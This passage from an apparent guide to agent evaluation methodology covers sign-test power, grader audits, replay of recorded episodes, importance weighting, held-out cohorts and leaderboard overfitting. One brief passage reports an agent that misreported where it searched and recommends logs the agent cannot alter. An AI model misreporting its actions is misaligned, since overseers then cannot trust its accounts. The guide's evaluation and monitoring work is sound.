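| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0/10 | not tested | 5/10 | 5 to 0 | 0.06 |

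The clinic result remains significant after correction for all twelve tests that the researchers had reserved for the paper (p = 0.003), while Sonnet's insurance result does not (p = 0.08). All three control episodes, in which an unrelated session moved, succeeded. Scripts had completed the scenarios beforehand, so an impossible task is unlikely to explain the score of 0 out of 16. The experiment doesn't separate the possible reasons for the improvement. Showing the new location saves the agent from having to return to the session record, which matters when it has only 48 actions, and also shows it a contradiction.

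The score rose from 0 to 2 with the reminder alone, and only one agent run in sixteen followed the link. With two discordant pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5, so the experiment couldn't show whether reminders work.

The reliability of these scores depends on the grading. After the agents had run, Kadu and colleagues tested their grading software on damaged copies of real episodes. They used two outside models, GPT-6 and Gemini, to devise the damage. In one test, GPT-6 was given only the rules and the file format, and the researchers built the damaged records from its descriptions. The software caught 24 of 26 damaged records, gave no verdict on the other two, and accepted all ten valid ones.

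In a tougher challenge, a Gemini agent designed the cases and wrote the program that produced them, which the researchers ran without reading. The software caught 25 of the 39 damaged records, counted 12 as clean, and reached no verdict on two. It also rejected 3 of the 16 valid records. Simple log checks caught 4 of the 39 damaged records. The researchers dispute 19 of Gemini's expected verdicts, some with good reason. For example, one "damaged" record was identical to the original. Without the disputed cases, the software caught 25 of 29 damaged records and counted two as clean. In one of those two, it missed a change in the final database to an appointment unrelated to the task.

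These figures show that a grader can pass its builders' tests and still have gaps that an outsider finds in an afternoon. They aren't error rates for the experiments, because real episodes don't contain forged records. The builders' own checks and audits also found eleven defects during development, and in seven of these cases the faulty code had already graded a recorded model episode.

### How many scenarios does the refund study need?

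The last check is on the design itself and needs only arithmetic. Suppose the team expects the reminder to win in 25% of scenarios and the plain version in 5%, with ties in the rest, which is roughly what would happen if the reminder raised the agent's success rate from 70% to 90%. About twelve of forty scenarios would then be discordant (not tied), and the reminder would have a 25/30, or 5/6, chance of winning each of those.

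With twelve discordant pairs, a split of nine to three gives p = 0.146 and ten to two gives 0.039, so the reminder has to win at least ten. The chance of that is

66 × (5/6)¹⁰ × (1/6)² + 12 × (5/6)¹¹ × (1/6) + (5/6)¹² ≈ 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.11 = 0.68.

Statisticians call this the *power* of the test. But the 68% figure assumes exactly twelve discordant pairs, and the number of pairs will vary. Twelve is also a favourable number, because with eleven the reminder still has to win ten, and the power drops to 43%. Averaged over all the numbers of discordant pairs that forty scenarios could produce, the power is about 57%.

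| Reminder wins / plain wins | Scenarios | Expected discordant pairs | Chance of five or fewer | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 5% | 40 | 12 | 1% | 57% |
| 25% / 5% | 60 | 18 | under 0.1% | 80% |
| 15% / 5% | 40 | 8 | 16% | 17% |
| 12.5% / 0% | 40 | 5 | 62% | 38% |

The fourth column matters because a study with five or fewer discordant pairs can't reach p < 0.05. In the Gemini insurance experiment, the panel won all five discordant pairs, and p was still 0.0625. The last row uses the clinic reminder's result, two wins and no losses in sixteen. That experiment used a different model and task and a very small sample, but it also tested a reminder to check a source, and its result suggests that the refund team's 25% may be optimistic.

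This arithmetic can show that a design won't work while there is still time to change it. Kadu and colleagues originally planned ten clinic scenarios. They wanted to be able to show both that the reminder worked better than nothing and that the displayed value worked better than the reminder. With their correction for two tests, that takes at least seven wins in one comparison and six in the other. No scenario can count as a win in both, because the reminder run would have to succeed for the first and fail for the second. Showing both therefore requires at least thirteen scenarios, so the team raised the number to sixteen before any model ran.

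The refund team could also fix the number of discordant pairs instead of the number of scenarios. A program would run scenarios in random order, report only how many pairs were discordant so far, and stop at seventeen. That takes about 57 scenarios on average and gives 86% power under the original assumption. With its current forty scenarios, the invented study would miss a 20-point improvement more than four times in ten. The stopping rule is a simple form of blinded sample-size review, and the sign test remains exact because the count doesn't show which condition is ahead. The team would have to write the rule into the manifest and keep the individual results hidden from everyone until the end.

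## What can replaying recorded runs show?

The invented refund team may not want to pay for 57 new scenarios when it already has recordings from development. It could instead run a *retrospective replay*, which applies a new model, rule or grader to episodes recorded earlier. A replay usually costs less than a new study because part of the work is already done. What it can show depends on which parts of the old episodes the team keeps and which it runs again.

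### Three procedures called replay

| Procedure | What stays fixed | What is new | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring a stored transcript | Everything the agent and the shop did | The verdict | Would another grader judge the same work differently? |
| Giving a new model the stored tool results | The customer's messages and the tools' replies | The model's replies | What would the new model do next, given this history? |
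| Restarting a live environment from a stored point | The shop's state and the conversation up to that point | Everything afterwards | How would the new agent finish from here? |

In the recorded episode, the agent looked up the headphones, saw that 30 days had passed and refused the refund. To re-score the episode, the team runs a repaired grader on that refusal. To replay it with stored tool results, the team gives a new model the same order and policy pages, and the model writes its own reply. To restart it, the team restores the shop's database to its state just before the refusal and lets the agent continue with working tools and a simulated customer who can answer questions.

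"Replay" can refer to several procedures, and even the more specific names for them can change meaning. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records agents' runs and replays them in several modes. In the September edition, "exact" replay runs everything again with the same model, and "semantic" replay runs it again with a model that may differ. The October edition keeps both names, but neither mode runs the agent. "Exact" checks whether a run could be repeated, and "semantic" compares recorded replies by the similarity of their text. A manifest for a replay should therefore list which parts come from the record and which run again.

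### Correcting a faulty grader

Re-scoring is the safest of these procedures because the agent doesn't act again. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, used a form of it to correct 4,320 episodes on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and change a shop's database. τ-bench's grading function works out how the database should look at the end by resetting it, carrying out the reference solution and taking a hash. It then leaves the reference solution's changes in place.

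This is harmless in τ-bench's own runner, which doesn't read the database again after grading. But Chen's harness graded each episode a second time after the session ended. The second grading compared the reference solution with itself, so an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database and compared the final state with the correct one. Running the same episodes again wasn't possible because the provider offered neither an effective random seed nor model versions guaranteed to stay the same. With the replay, the number of episodes passing the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

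Two checks support this reconstruction. All 33,402 tool results matched the recorded ones character for character. The fault couldn't have affected the 137 episodes that had reached the step limit, and those episodes kept their original labels.

| Agent | Success before correction | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | about 64% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
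| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The correction moved DeepSeek from first place to third. Its original lead of 0.3 points was too small to mean anything, and so is the corrected gap of 1.2 points between the top two Qwen models. But DeepSeek now trails the leader by 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 15.6. Subtracting the same number of points from every agent could not have corrected the ranking.

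Chen also tried to audit the grader of a second benchmark but failed, because that benchmark creates its reference end state only while its own software is running, and an outside program couldn't rebuild that state from the log. A team that may want to re-score its episodes later should check beforehand that it can reset the environment and rerun the logged calls.

### Where the record runs out

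Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a format for recording an agent's steps and its stated reasons. They claim that replaying these records lets a team compare models and prompts on real production data without access to the live systems. For example, they want to find out whether a new prompt would lead to systematically different reasoning across 200 past incidents. Stored tool results can answer that question only until the agent does something it didn't do in the recorded run. The record doesn't contain what would have happened after that, so it can't show whether the agent would have found the right cause of an incident.

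In the refund example, a model that has read the reminder might ask the customer when the fault appeared. The old agent never asked, so the recording contains no answer. The replay software can stop, supply a recorded reply to another question, or have a language model invent one. The episode has no outcome if the software stops, and if it continues, the outcome depends partly on a reply that the customer never gave to that question.

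A small chance of leaving the record at each step adds up over an episode. If the new agent matches the record at each step with probability 0.95, independently of the other steps, it stays on the record for all 20 steps of an episode with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Of forty such refund episodes, about 14 would stay on the record and 26 would leave it.

Scoring only the 14 wouldn't solve this. An agent that takes the same actions as the old one and receives the same results leaves the shop's database in the same state, so the grade is the same. Every pair would be a tie, and the sign test uses only pairs with different grades. If the reminder helps, it does so by changing what the agent does, and the replay can't finish episodes where the agent acts differently.

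Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric on ten recorded workflows in which agents decide whether to release a piece of software. The test used NovaFabric's "mocked" mode, which keeps the old model's replies and reruns the surrounding program, the reverse of giving a new model old tool results. None of the ten replays made a live model call, but only two completed the work within 300 seconds.

The other eight were waiting for outside machines. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traced this to a missing feature. The software substituted recorded replies for the model but not for the tools, so the replayed programs were trying to reach real hosts. The replay log had counted those tool calls as served from the record, which hid the problem.

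Live tools can also do damage. If the refund team replayed a successful episode this way, the shop could send the customer a second $60. NovaFabric therefore sorts tools by how much they can change and replaces those above a permitted level with harmless stand-ins. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili's October report, the current version can supply recorded results for some kinds of tools. By default, it ends the replay with an error if a call doesn't match the record. Nobody has repeated the ten-workflow test with this version.

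A replay also can't use what the recorder missed. In an early NovaFabric build, the logs of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every real recording, with no error message. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching in Montreal when its request was for Ashburn. They recommend logging tool calls with software that the agent can't alter.

### When logged decisions are enough

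A log can provide an unbiased estimate of a new system's performance if the old system chose its actions at random. Li, Chu, Langford and Wang showed how in a 2011 paper on choosing news stories for website visitors. They studied *contextual bandits*, problems in which a system sees a case, makes one choice and observes only the result of that choice.

Suppose the refund shop can pay at once, ask for a photo or pass the request to an employee. For each of 3,000 requests, it rolls a die to choose among the three and records the result. The team then considers a new rule, under which the shop would ask for a photo if the product is electronic and pay at once otherwise. The team averages the recorded results of the roughly 1,000 requests in which the random choice matched the rule.

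This average is an unbiased estimate of how the rule would have done, because the roll of the die determined which requests stayed in the sample. If an employee had instead asked for photos mainly from customers who seemed dishonest, the sample would contain too many such customers.

The method works only if the team knows the probability of each logged action and every action the new rule might take had some chance of being logged. The cases must also be independent draws from the population of interest, so that one choice doesn't affect the next case.

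If the actions had unequal probabilities, the team can correct for this with *importance weights*. Write μ for the probability that the old system took the logged action and π for the probability that the new one would take it. Each result gets the weight π/μ. For a given case, the expected weighted result is the sum over all possible actions of

μ × (π/μ) × result = π × result,

which is what the new system would achieve on average.

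An agent makes many choices per episode, and each one affects what it sees next. The correction still works in principle if the team multiplies the weights of all the steps. Suppose the old agent chose between two actions by coin toss at each step, while the new one takes the first action with probability 0.8. The weight is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for each logged first action and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for each logged second action. These average to 1, as they should. But a 20-step episode with ten of each action gets a total weight of 0.64¹⁰, about 0.01, while one with twenty first actions gets 1.6²⁰, about 12,000.

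The estimate remains unbiased but comes to depend on a few rare episodes. As a rule of thumb, statisticians divide the number of episodes by the average squared weight to estimate how many unweighted episodes would give the same precision. The average squared weight here is 1.36 for one step and 1.36²⁰, about 469, for twenty.

| Steps per episode | Chance of staying on the record (0.95 per step) | Average squared weight (coin-toss example) | What 10,000 weighted episodes are worth |
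|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.36 | about 7,400 |
| 5 | 77% | 4.65 | about 2,100 |
| 10 | 60% | 21.6 | about 460 |
| 20 | 36% | 469 | about 21 |

The team could cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. A language model that samples its replies does choose at random, but a transcript contains only the chosen text, not its probability. A reply may also consist of hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability, so a 20-step episode has thousands of weights to multiply unless the team can group all the wordings that lead to the same tool call.

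### Restarting from a stored state

A restart avoids this difficulty because the environment can respond to whatever the new agent does. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restarted twelve failed computer tasks from saved states. Three GPT-5.6 models each tried to recover by retrying, verifying the current result, or replacing the agent. Each model tried each method eight times per task, for a total of 864 episodes. For a given model and saved state, only the recovery action and the randomness of the model's replies varied.

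Researchers often judge such tests by how consistently repeated runs pick the same best action. For the model Luna, with one run per action, two sets of runs agreed in 85.4% of comparisons. In all of those comparisons, every action had failed, so all the actions tied at zero. Luna's success rate on separate runs was 1.4%. Picking models and actions by agreement gave a success rate of 1.3%, compared with 6.5% when picking them by average result.

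In 487 of the 864 episodes, the model broke the test's rules for carrying out a recovery. These episodes counted as failures, so the low success rates partly reflect the models' failure to follow instructions. The refund team would need to report such failures separately, or a reader could mistake a formatting problem for an inability to recover.

The saved states also come from another agent's mistakes. Restarting a new agent from these states can show how well it recovers from them, but not how often it would reach them on its own. For example, a refund agent that always reads the whole policy might never reach the point where the old agent was about to refuse.

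### When the outcomes already exist

Every replay uses recorded episodes whose results somebody may already have seen. A plan made after the runs were recorded is therefore weak evidence unless the team can show that it hadn't looked at the results.

Chen mainly tested whether the simulated customer's language, English or Chinese, matters. Chen preregistered the design and took the 4,320 episodes from an archive. The plan fixed the comparison but did not protect against the faulty grader, which had marked 1,244 failed episodes as successes.

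Preregistration adds little to the correction itself, since a replayed database either matches the correct one or doesn't. Chen had more choice in how to analyze the change in the ranking. Chen added the comparison of agents in the paper's second version, after the corrected labels existed, so it is best read as exploratory.

Chen also froze the designs of three further experiments before the main runs, then changed some of them after the pilots. The methods section describes two changes. Chen dropped an agent from another vendor because it never "collapsed" (got stuck sending a string of almost empty replies) in 120 pilot episodes. Chen had also planned to have a language model review 200 collapsed episodes from the archive, but the archive held only 106, so the model reviewed them all. The limitations section doesn't match this account, because it instead describes two dropped arms of the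 second experiment.

Chen lists dropping the agent as a deviation, although a preregistered stopping rule covered it. Dropping it left open whether the findings hold for other vendors' models. Chen switched to 106 episodes because only that many records existed, not because of what was in them. The original plan to draw 200 suggests that Chen hadn't yet examined the archive closely.

The preregistration also recorded a prediction that failed. Chen expected translating the error messages into Chinese to reduce collapses the most, but it reduced them the least. The collapse rate fell from 9.8% to 4.5%, compared with 0.6% when Chen translated the tool descriptions instead. However, the English episodes came from the archive, and Chen ran the translated ones at least a day later, so a change at the provider could explain some of the decrease. Chen couldn't rule this out by interleaving the conditions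 because the English one had already run.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) uses only public recordings and makes no model calls. It examines a predictor that estimates from the beginning of an episode whether the agent will succeed. An evaluator could save money by stopping the episode once the predictor's confidence reaches 95%. Recordings are suitable for testing this because stopping an episode doesn't change its earlier steps, and the log includes the actual outcome.

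Cao trained the predictor on nine models' attempts at SWE-bench Verified and applied it to the tenth, holding out each model in turn. The predictor would have stopped 2,822 of 4,989 episodes, and about 93% of those predictions were correct. But when it predicted success for gpt-5-mini, its average confidence was 97% and it was right only 78% of the time.

Cao fixed numerical criteria for each stage of the audit. To count as a widespread problem, the predictor's errors had to differ between models by a median of at least 5 percentage points. The medians were 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures, so the audit found no widespread problem. It did find persistent errors in two of twenty combinations of model and prediction type: predicted successes for gpt-5-mini and predicted failures for Claude Opus 4.6.

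Cao picked out those two combinations because their errors were large and consistent, then tested them further on the same recordings by varying the training models, the confidence threshold and the selection of tasks. These tests make it unlikely that a few odd tasks caused the errors, but they can't correct for the role of chance in which two of the twenty combinations stood out. Cao had also already used the recordings for a preregistered analysis of a different question, and turned to this one after that analysis failed to give a robust result. The paper discloses this.

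A second archive, from the benchmark TerminalBench, did not confirm the pattern. For gpt-5-mini, the predictor never became confident enough of success to stop an episode, so there was nothing to measure. For Opus, it made 45 confident predictions of failure, with an error of 6 points and a 95% interval from −11 to 26. That result fit none of the categories Cao had defined beforehand. Cao recorded it as a deviation and treated the error as not persistent.

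In the same archive, 17,642 of the 52,104 entries contained no steps. The usable entries covered only 33 of 49 models and 9 of 26 harnesses, so the gaps removed entire systems rather than a random third of the episodes. If the refund team had kept only episodes that ended normally, an agent that crashes on difficult requests would look better in the archive than in the shop.

A plan for analysing an archive should state which results the team has already seen and how it will treat incomplete records. If the team leaves part of the archive unopened until it freezes the plan, it can still make real predictions about that part.

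### Where replay works well

Replay is good for testing changes to the software around the model. If the refund team keeps the model's replies and the tool results fixed and runs a new version of the harness, any change in behaviour comes from the harness, provided nothing else in the program is random. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric's tool for comparing recordings on 140 pairs that each differed by one deliberate change. The tool found all 140 changes and reported no false ones, but real software updates often change several things at once. The current tool also returns one error code for runs that differ and another for runs it couldn't compare, so a missing recording isn't mistaken for a successful test.

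Stored episodes are equally useful for checking graders. The refund team can run a repaired grader on all its recordings, in both conditions, and read every case where the verdict changes. Chen recommends grading each finished episode twice and requiring the same verdict both times. This check needs no model call and would have exposed the τ-bench fault.

A team can also use recordings to test components that observe the agent without influencing it, such as a cost counter or a monitor that alerts an employee. The test isn't valid if the component would affect later steps. For example, if the monitor's alarm would make the agent start over, the recording doesn't contain the second attempt.

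Finally, replay can help a team decide whether a full study is worth running. The refund team could give its model the recorded history up to each step, with and without the reminder, and compare the next action. Because each step starts from the recorded history, early differences don't accumulate. The team should sample each version several times, because the next action also varies by chance. If the reminder almost never changes an action, forty scenarios will probably produce few discordant pairs beyond those due to chance. If it often makes the agent ask when a fault appeared, the team has a hypothesis to test on held-out scenarios, where a customer can answer the question.

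## What does a held-out cohort support that replay does not?

A replay can show the invented refund team that its reminder changes what the agent does next, but the team has to run new episodes to find out whether the change leads to better decisions.

Scenarios that influenced no earlier decision can show whether the reminder works beyond the cases that inspired it. New episodes on the development scenarios wouldn't be enough, because the team wrote the reminder to suit those scenarios. How far the result generalizes depends on what the team withheld.

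### What a team can withhold

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) sorts 17 agent benchmarks by how general an ability each is claimed to measure, and argues that this claim determines what to hold out. A benchmark that is claimed to cover a whole domain needs held-out tasks, because developers can otherwise take shortcuts that work only for the tasks in the set. Most of the 17 had no suitable hold-out, and seven had none at all and no indication that one would be added. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, criticises studies for claiming generalisation at different levels, which leaves readers unable to tell whether an agent coped with new instructions, new tasks or a new environment.

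For the refund study the options would be:

| What the team withholds | Example | What a success would show | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | New customers with familiar problems | The reminder doesn't depend on particular messages | Other kinds of request |
| A kind of task | Exchanges, if development covered only refunds | It helps with a different problem in the same shop | Other businesses |
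| A domain | An airline's cancellation desk | It helps outside the shop | Every domain the team didn't try |
| A later period | Requests from next January | It survives new products, policies and customers | Changes after January |
| A model | One from another developer | It doesn't depend on one model's habits | New tasks, unless the team withholds those too |

A team can withhold several of these at once, but that makes a failure harder to explain. If the reminder has no effect on a new model at an airline desk, the cause could be the model, the airline setting or both.

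In a study of how to train tool-using agents, Sakib held out types of tool fault, which is less common. The tools failed in five ways during training, and the final tests added two new faults: a tool that saves a change but reports a timeout, and a record returned with a field missing. Sakib tested whether agents cope worse with unfamiliar faults when all their training attempts at a task involve the same faults. The frozen plan allowed a loss of up to 3 percentage points. Agents trained this way did 2.3 points better than the others (90% interval −0.4 to 5.2), so they passed. Sakib limits the conclusion to the two new faults.

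### Old data cut in two, and outcomes that don't exist yet

Suppose the refund team has 200 finished episodes and sets 50 aside before developing a method. Those 50 can expose a method that fits only the other 150. But their outcomes are already on the team's disk, so readers have to trust that nobody looked at them. The 50 also come from the same weeks, return policy and agent version as the rest. If the team instead freezes its method and then runs new episodes, the outcomes don't exist yet when the method is frozen, and conditions may have changed in ways the team didn't choose.

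*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from both replay and a held-out cohort for a single prediction formula. The researchers work at Meta on a chat assistant that can use tools, but they study how much people use it, not whether it completes a task. Meta tests a new version by giving it to some users and comparing their engagement with that of other users over seven days. Teams propose more versions than they can test this way, so the researchers want to predict the result before any user sees the version.

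The researchers run each version on 4,832 fixed conversations, and a classifier estimates how likely the user would be to return within six hours. A formula combines this score with three other features, one of which records whether the new version is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier than the version it would replace. The researchers fitted the formula to past experiments, froze it, and applied it to two later batches.

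The formula makes a call when its interval for the change in engagement excludes zero, and otherwise abstains. Li, Nath and colleagues summarise the calls with an F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + all significant experimental results).

It reaches 100% if the formula calls every significant change correctly and makes no other calls. A "reversed" call predicts a rise where the experiment found a significant fall, or vice versa.

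| Comparisons | Experiments | F1, classifier alone | F1, frozen formula | Reversed calls, classifier alone | Reversed calls, frozen formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 286 from completed data | 14 | 75.8% | 82.9% | 8 | 2 |
| 84 held out within those 286 | 4 | 70.0% | 87.3% | 6 | 0 |
| 90 from the first batch after the freeze | 5 | 0.0% | 77.2% | 22 | 0 |
| 113 from the second batch after the freeze | 8 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 | 0 |

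On the 84 older comparisons, the classifier alone seemed adequate. In the next batch, it made 32 calls and got none right. It reversed the direction in 22 of them, all comparisons between versions from different tiers. The older hold-out gave no reason to expect this failure. The frozen formula, which already included the tier feature, got the direction right in all 22.

In the second batch, the formula made 75 calls. The experiments confirmed 58 of them and found no significant change for the other 17. Most of the formula's advantage again came from comparisons across tiers. On the 78 comparisons within a tier, it scored 66.7%, compared with 63.0% for the classifier alone. When the researchers resampled whole experiments, this gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 points. That is a weak result for the most common use, since Meta's teams mostly choose between checkpoints or system prompts for models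 in the same tier.

Li, Nath and colleagues have versioned records showing that the formula and its outputs existed before any user saw the new versions. They chose how to analyse the results, including the split by tier, after the outcomes were in. This hardly matters for the main comparison, because no reasonable scoring rule would rank 31 reversed calls above none. It matters more for the tier pattern, which they noticed in the first batch. The second batch showed the same pattern, with 97.1% for the formula and 3.0% for the classifier across tiers, although no plan had specified that test.

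The 113 comparisons are also weaker evidence than 113 independent comparisons would be. They come from eight experiments that contributed 1 to 36 comparisons each, and comparisons within an experiment can share a control group. Weighting every experiment equally lowers the formula's F1 from 81.1% to 63.0%.

### Leaked scenarios and exposure history

A scenario can lose its held-out status without its file changing. For example, someone might post it online and a later model might train on it, or a developer might read a transcript while investigating a crash and then edit the prompt. Running a hosted model on the scenarios also sends them to the provider, which may keep them. The hashes in the manifest still match in all these cases, so the team needs a separate record of which people and systems have had access.

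Sakib's final test used tasks from a pool of 300 that was separate from the training tasks. Sakib had already inspected this pool three times before the freeze, during calibration, the pilot run and a software check, and so calls it "separate from training but not an untouched holdout". On these tasks, agents whose practice attempts shared faults succeeded 66.8% of the time when tools failed, compared with 61.8% for the others. Neither group had trained on the tasks, so memorisation can't explain the gap. The earlier inspections could still have influenced the study's design, and Sakib accepts that they weaken the final figures as confirmation.

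Held-out status also depends on how the data are used, not just on the file, because a folder named "held_out" can keep its name through any number of projects. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) study whether agents follow a plan that specifies which record to read first. Forty of their 96 retail tasks come from what they call a previously held-out source group, but they add that this label doesn't make their own study a fresh held-out evaluation.

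In *ClawProBench*, Xiao (2026) froze 68 workplace tasks for agents under a tag dated 11 May 2026. Before the freeze, Xiao ran the candidate tasks on six models and favored tasks that some models passed and others failed, that produced a wide spread of scores, or that revealed something about safety. Xiao revised or removed tasks that were broken, ambiguous or too easy. The paper calls the result a "calibrated selector freeze" rather than a permanently unseen test set, and says the tasks aren't a representative sample of workplace requests.

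These qualifications limit what a score on the 68 tasks means. If one of the six calibration models also appears on the leaderboard, Xiao chose the tasks partly based on that model's results. Xiao did not use results from models outside the six, but those models are still scored on tasks where other models disagreed. Xiao has also published the tasks, so any model trained since then may have seen them. To deal with this, Xiao proposes releasing new tasks in stages, keeping a record of retired tasks, and labelling each leaderboard entry as zero-shot, tuned or exposed to the benchmark.

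A public set can still support comparisons that require the tasks to stay the same but not to be secret. Xiao ran four models through four releases of OpenClaw, the software that gives the agents their tools. The model deepseek-v4-flash passed 15 of the 68 tasks on all three attempts with the April release, and 25 with the May release. The tasks and the model's name were the same both times, so the difference came from the software, from chance or from an unannounced change at the provider. A leak that preceded both runs would have affected both.

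The manifest for the refund study could include a short exposure record that lists who wrote and read the scenarios, which models have run on them and when, whether anyone saw the outcomes, and where the text has appeared. "None known" is an acceptable entry.

### How a cohort gets used up

Even a secret cohort becomes less useful as a held-out test each time the team sees a result, because the team learns something about these particular scenarios. How quickly this happens depends on whether the team chose its questions in advance.

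Suppose the team wants the success rate of each of k prompts on n scenarios, and writes down all k prompts before seeing any result. By a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one measured rate is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For k prompts, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most k times larger. Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(40k) / 2n),

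so the worst error grows on the order of √(log k / n). With forty scenarios, t is 21 percentage points for one prompt and 32 points for a hundred. A hundred times as many questions make the guarantee only half as wide again.

Now suppose each new prompt depends on whether the last one did better or worse. The team could be trying either of two prompts after one result, any of four after two, and any of 2ᵏ after k. It tries only about k of them, but different results would have led it to others, as in Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths. The bound therefore has to cover all 2ᵏ prompts, and because log 2ᵏ is proportional to k, the error can now grow as fast as √(k / n).

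A contestant can come close to this worst case without reading any customer's message. Suppose the contestant submits a random list of "refund" or "refuse" decisions and learns only whether it scored above or below half. The contestant does this k times, reverses every list that scored below half, and then takes a majority vote of all the lists for each scenario. After the reversals, each list is right slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. The table compares the expected score of this combined list with that of the best single list among k.

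| Lists submitted, k | Best single list, 40 scenarios | Combined list, 40 scenarios | Best single list, 400 scenarios | Combined list, 400 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 65% | 54% | 55% |
| 40 | 67% | 79% | 55% | 60% |
| 100 | 70% | 90% | 56% | 65% |

The contestant would be back at 50% on new scenarios. Few developers would do this deliberately, but a team that keeps only the edits that raise its score is doing a milder version of the same thing.

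*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse a hold-out set more safely. The analyst explores a training set freely but can query the hold-out only through a program, which computes each answer on both sets. If the two answers roughly agree, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the hold-out. If they disagree, it returns the hold-out answer with random noise added and counts the query toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the analyst can no longer use the hold-out. The method draws on differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. If an answer barely depends on any one scenario, the analyst can't use it to tune a prompt to that scenario's peculiarities.

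Competitions need something simpler, because contestants expect a leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes showing a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score. The contestant with random lists would learn very little, since most lists don't set a new best. The method limits the number of possible score histories a team can see. With a margin of one percentage point, a team can climb at most a hundred times, however often it submits. Blum and Hardt also tested the method on real submissions to a Kaggle competition and found that the leaderboard remained useful.

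The Ladder requires a larger test set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that it needs a number of cases proportional to M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts a contestant controls and ε is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error requires eight times as many cases, and a contestant having ten accounts instead of one requires ten times as many.

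These methods work better for competitions with many thousands of cases than for agent evaluations. By the same rule, forty scenarios would give an error of about (1/40)^(1/3), or 29 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms. *AI Agents That Matter* puts typical agent benchmarks at a few hundred samples, which would still give an error of around 15 points. The refund team is better off using its forty scenarios to answer one frozen question and then treating them as development data.

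### A frozen choice and its later rivals

Researchers are most tempted to ask a second question when the answer to the first disappoints. *COVER* (Sugumar and Gopinath, 2026) shows how to do this honestly. It studies systems in which a *router* reads a task and decides which of several worker agents should handle it. The workers cover five groups of tools, including messaging and reminders. Sugumar and Gopinath ran all 16 permitted teams (each worker alone, each pair, and all five together) on each of 14 held-out tasks, which produced 224 results.

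With such a table, anyone can score a router by looking up the result of the team it picks for each task. This is a kind of replay, but the router can't make a choice that has no recorded result, because it makes one choice per task and the table covers every option.

Sugumar and Gopinath froze one router and set a pass criterion before running the held-out tasks. To pass, the router's teams had to score, on average, within 0.10 of the best team for each task, on a scale where 1 means that a team completed every required step safely. The best teams averaged 0.768 and the router's teams 0.637, a shortfall of 0.131, so the router failed.

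Sugumar and Gopinath then scored several other selection rules on the same table. None met the criterion, and the best reached 0.655, the same score as using all five workers every time. They had fitted these rules to development results only, but they still label them retrospective because they chose which rules to try after reading the held-out summary. They do not replace the frozen score with the later ones.

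With 14 tasks, the gap between 0.637 and 0.655 is a quarter of one task, so the table gives little reason to prefer the later rule. It also doesn't firmly establish that the frozen router misses the target, since the 95% interval for its shortfall runs from 0.042 to 0.244. The target may be slightly too high, because it takes the best of 16 teams after the fact, and a team that ran once may have been lucky. The criterion also ignored cost, although the frozen router used three workers on average instead of five. The frozen test settles only that the router didn't meet the requirement its designers had set. The 14 tasks were variants of task families that the developers already knew, so the study provides little evidence about new kinds of task.

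### New models, familiar decisions

Agents often base decisions on documents that a search engine or recommender chose for them, and a one-sided selection can sway those decisions. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) wanted to predict the size of this effect with a short test, and held out some models.

The agent makes six workplace decisions, such as where to hire. Each answer scores 0 for the office-centred option, 1 for a mixed one and 2 for the remote-work option. The agent makes all six decisions after reading five documents that favour office work and, in a separate run, after reading five that favour remote work. The short test's result is the average difference in score between the two runs. Usman uses that number, without any fitting, as the prediction for the difference that 45 other documents on each side would make.

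Usman developed the protocol with four families of open-weight models, froze it, and then tested three more families whose results nobody had inspected. Three families and six decisions make 18 held-out combinations. The predicted and observed effects had a rank correlation of 0.855. The average error was 0.167, compared with 0.436 for a rule that always predicts no effect.

After the results were in, a reviewer asked for a stronger baseline, which predicts that each new model will move as far as the development models did on average on the same decision. Its average error was 0.369. Usman labels this comparison post hoc, but it is informative because it shows that the average behaviour of the development models predicted new models poorly, and the short test predicted them much better.

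The frozen plan also had a warning rule, which flags a combination if the short test shows an effect of at least 0.20 in either direction. It flagged nine of the 13 combinations that turned out to have effects that large, and flagged no others. For one of the nine, the short test got the direction wrong. It suggested that the model LFM2.5 would move 0.20 against the documents on office investment, but with the longer reading the model moved 0.30 toward them. This still counts as a success under the rule, which ignores direction.

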